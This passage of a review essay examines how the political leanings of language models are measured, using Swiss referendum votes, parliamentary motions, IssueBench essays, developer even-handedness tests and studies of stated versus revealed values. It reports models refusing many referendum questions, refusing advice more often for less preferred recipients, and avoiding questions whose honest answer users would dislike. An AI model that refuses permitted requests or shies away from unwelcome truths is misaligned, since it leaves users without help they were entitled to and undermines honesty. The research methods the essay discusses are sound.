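| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83 | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81 | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Command A | 77 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 |
| Mistral Large | 50 | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 |

Mistral's 82 per cent is based on only about 28 answers, because it refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions. Refusal rates also varied with the length of the text, but not in the same direction for every model. Gemini refused 98 per cent of the votes when it had the German summaries but 13 per cent when it had the full text. Grok rarely refused when it had a summary, but with the two longer versions it refused 22 to 27 per cent of the votes in German and 50 to 73 per cent in French.

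### Does the shift show a change of politics?

Barmettler's main explanation is that smartvote's questions are about principles, while a referendum is about a specific bill with costs. This overstates the contrast, because the smartvote question on whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month is about as concrete as a bill. The smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against, while the referendum summaries did not.

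A tendency to reject change could also explain the shift. Left-wing parties recommend voting yes on more proposals for change, so a model that rejects more proposals will match them less often even if its political views are the same. Barmettler suggests this too, and it fits Grok and Mistral well. But the other six models voted yes on 45 to 65 per cent of the German summaries, so it can't fully explain the shift for them.

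Some models may have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters on 47 of the 48 proposals. To check for memory, Barmettler compared votes held before a model's release with votes held afterwards, whose results can't have been in its training data. Command A sided with the majority on 80 per cent of the earlier votes and 75 per cent of the later ones, and Llama on 75 and 62.5 per cent. Neither difference is statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so the check could easily have missed a moderate effect of memory. These figures also don't show whether GPT-5.4 remembered the results, and its near-perfect record is the one that most needs explaining.

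Perfect memory of referendum results could explain the shift towards the centre, though Barmettler argues that it couldn't because knowing the result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. A model that always picks the winning side agrees with each party exactly as often as that party wins. If the Centre wins more referendums than the SP, which is likely in a country where governments seek broad compromises, such a model will look centrist. The number of times GPT-5.4 agrees with a party can differ from that party's number of wins by at most one. Publishing each party's success rate next to the models' results would show how much of the centre peak comes from picking the winning side.

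The answer scale also changed, from four options to two. Barmettler says that this lowers agreement but can't reverse the order of the parties. It can, since shortening the scale moved a party from last place to first in the made-up example with five statements. Still, it would be surprising if the scale alone moved all eight models the same way. Researchers could test this by reducing the smartvote answers to yes and no and repeating the calculation.

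The correlation of –0.25 is the weakest part of the evidence. With eight models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about –0.8 and +0.6, so the study could have missed a correlation even if smartvote is a fairly good predictor. The models' similarity makes a correlation even harder to find, because if their smartvote positions are almost the same, the small differences between them may be mostly noise. The common shift of all eight models is much better evidence that the two instruments give different results.

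A model that types "yes" under a referendum text is also answering a question, because its vote has no effect. The experiment therefore compares two questionnaires, one of which looks more like a ballot paper.

### Thousands of parliamentary motions

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* used far more proposals and got a different result. The researchers collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, along with each party's votes. They showed the models only the action each motion proposed, without the reasons for it, and told them to vote for or against. On the Spanish motions, models could also abstain.

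In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with parties on the right, such as the PVV and FvD in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain. Questionnaires usually find the same pattern, but in the Swiss referendums models agreed most with centre parties. The result also partly counts against Barmettler's prediction that models will move to the right in any country once they face concrete trade-offs. It is only partial evidence because a motion presented without its background may not mention any trade-offs.

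The two studies may conflict partly because they tested different models. The parliamentary study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all much older or smaller than those in the Swiss experiment. The type of proposal may matter too. Opposition parties use motions to demand action from the government, so a tendency to say "for" could bring a model closer to them. Both studies would be easier to interpret if they reported how closely always answering yes, or always answering no, would match each party.

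The same study placed the AI models on a map based on the Chapel Hill survey of experts. It fitted a statistical model to the parties' votes and expert ratings, then used it to predict a rating for each AI model from its votes. On the Dutch cultural axis, the progressive parties scored about 1 to 2. The AI models scored about 5 to 6, close to the Christian democrats, although the AI models' votes agreed most with those of left-wing parties. The agreement figures are probably the better guide here, because a projection can make an unusual mix of votes look centrist.

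In another test, the researchers changed only the party that had supposedly proposed a motion. Most models supported motions less when they were attributed to right-wing parties, and GPT-4o mini did so in all three countries. VAA statements don't name a sponsor, so a model could do well on a VAA and still judge the same proposal differently depending on the party behind it when assessing it for a member of parliament.

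### What models write for users

People ask chatbots to write more often than they ask them to vote. IssueBench measures the stances models take when they write, using prompts drawn from real requests. Röttger and colleagues gave these prompts to eight models from late 2024 and had another model judge whether each text was for, against or neutral on the issue. If at least half of a model's texts on an issue took the same stance, they counted it as the model's default stance.

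Every model had a default stance on more than 70 per cent of the issues when the request didn't ask for one. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these, positive on 67 and negative on 44. Some of the one-sided texts were about crimes such as domestic violence, where hardly anyone would want balance. But the model also wrote positively about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, on which American voters disagree, while it stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion.

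For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the texts with the opinions of Democratic and Republican voters on a website where volunteers answer political questions. They subtracted the share of opponents from the share of supporters to get a score from –1 to 1. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from the Democrats and 0.8 from the Republicans. But the models differed from typical Democrats on the death penalty, scoring around –0.5 while Democratic voters were almost evenly split (–0.04).

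The default stance also affected the responses users got when they asked for a particular side. GPT-4o mini consistently followed instructions to write positively on 167 issues and negatively on 197. It often added an unrequested point for the other side. The more positive its default stance on an issue, the less often it wrote a purely negative text on request.

These texts are closer to conduct than a vote in an experiment is, because a user might publish them or hand them in. The left-wing leaning seen in questionnaires therefore isn't only a product of the multiple-choice format. However, Röttger and colleagues didn't give the same models a VAA, so their results can't show whether a questionnaire would have predicted which issues the models would write about one-sidedly.

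### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Developers have built their own tests from ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help for opposing political sides, such as an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and one supporting the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had helped both sides equally well, mentioned opposing views, or refused.

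| Model | Even-handed (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 |

The first four scores are too close together to rank the models. Their settings also differed, since Claude had its usual system prompt, with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic also trains Claude to discuss politics without revealing a side.

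GPT-5 gave the same verdict as Claude on 92 per cent of the pairs in a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and Claude differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107,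 and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones.

The two tests can disagree with IssueBench even if all three are accurate. A model that writes equally good essays for and against a carbon tax gets a perfect score on Anthropic's test, even if it praises the tax whenever a user asks for an essay without naming a side. OpenAI's neutral questions should detect some of this bias.

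OpenAI also applied its grading to a sample of real ChatGPT responses and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent showed signs of political bias. No questionnaire can provide such a figure, but it is hard to interpret because it covers all responses, including recipes and code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones. The share of political responses that showed bias would be more useful, as would separate figures for users on the left and right.

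### Stated values and later choices

Other researchers have compared what models say they value with what they choose, mostly outside party politics. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values, then 3,000 situations in which people had asked for advice on Reddit. For each situation, the models chose between actions that reflected different values. Across the ten values, the questionnaire scores and the choices had an average correlation of only 0.32. The correlation was 0.41 for 47 people who did both, so a weak link isn't peculiar to AI.

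The ten models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99, and they matched the average person's equally well. This may be because some actions were better advice than others. If so, the choices reflect what models and people consider sensible more than what they value.

The size of the gap also depends on the answer format. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated Chiu and colleagues' comparison of stated values with choices in dilemmas, using 24 models. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both parts, the two resulting rankings of its values correlated at about 0.2. When it could say "equal" or "depends" about the abstract values, and only its clear preferences counted, the correlation rose to about 0.7. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because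 too few clear choices remained to make a ranking. A researcher can therefore make the same model look consistent or inconsistent by changing when it may abstain.

The UK AI Security Institute tested behaviour that was less like the original question. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a list of 72 possible donation recipients and asked five leading models which recipient they preferred in every pair. In separate conversations, the models then advised users, answered reading questions and worked on longer tasks.

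| Behaviour | Link with the model's stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions correctly when a recipient would benefit | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, the opposite in one, no link in two |
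| Longer tasks that require several steps | No link found |

The models' answers predicted their behaviour best where the behaviour resembled the question. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, so the high correlations mainly show that the models are consistent across conversations. Even so, a user who asks for advice gets the model's preference without having asked for it. The refusals matter too, because a user interested in a less preferred recipient had to ask more often to get an answer. The models' answers predicted little about the quality of their work, and Zhou and Ackerman found a similarly weak link when they promised models a preferred outcome.

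Questions about a model's own habits are little better at predicting what it does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 items about chatbot behaviours such as agreeing too readily or refusing harmless requests. Models described themselves consistently, but only their answers about wordiness matched their behaviour. Games with payoffs show a similar gap. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict the last round of several games, and the predictions were most consistently off for the model's own winnings.

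In most of these studies, a choice has no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models do the tasks they chose. Given two questions from users, all 20 tended to avoid the one whose honest answer the user wouldn't like. On average, the effect was equivalent to a model choosing the other question about 86 per cent of the time if the two were otherwise equal. The models also avoided requests for ethical judgements. These preferences could affect a system that decides which requests to handle first, although a chatbot can't normally pick its users' questions. Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models beforehand what they would choose, so the study doesn't show whether a questionnaire would predict these choices, but its results could be used to test one.

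### What could take the place of a vote

A language model's closest equivalent to a vote is a task in which a political leaning would change what somebody receives. These tasks differ so much that each needs its own criterion.

| Use of the model | What researchers could record | What a useful questionnaire would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Writing for users | The side a text takes when the user hasn't named one | The issues on which texts are one-sided |
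| Moderating political posts | Harmless posts removed, by the political side of the post | Whose posts the system wrongly removes more often |
| Summarising debates for a parliament or newspaper | Arguments that the summary leaves out | Whose arguments go missing |
| Assessing grant applications | Scores for identical applications from differently named groups | Which groups lose points |

A model's answers may predict its behavior in one use but not in another. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that telling a model to play a political role changed how strictly it classified texts in sensitive tasks, but found no simple link between a position on the political compass and harm in such tasks. A company choosing a model for moderation can't rely on the model's score for essays.

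Researchers also need more cases than eight models can provide. They could ask one model about each of IssueBench's 212 issues in a questionnaire, collect its essays on the same issues, and correlate the two sets of results. For a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.4 with 212 issues, compared with about –0.5 to 0.8 with eight models. The questionnaire answers and the essays should come from the same model version with the same system prompt.

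Even a strong correlation might not make the questionnaire useful. Röttger and colleagues found that texts from different models expressed almost the same stances, so one model's essays may predict another's very well. A questionnaire should predict a model's essays better than another model's essays do, just as a VAA should do better than a fixed list of popular parties. If it doesn't, whoever plans to use the model would learn more by testing it on a sample of the actual work.
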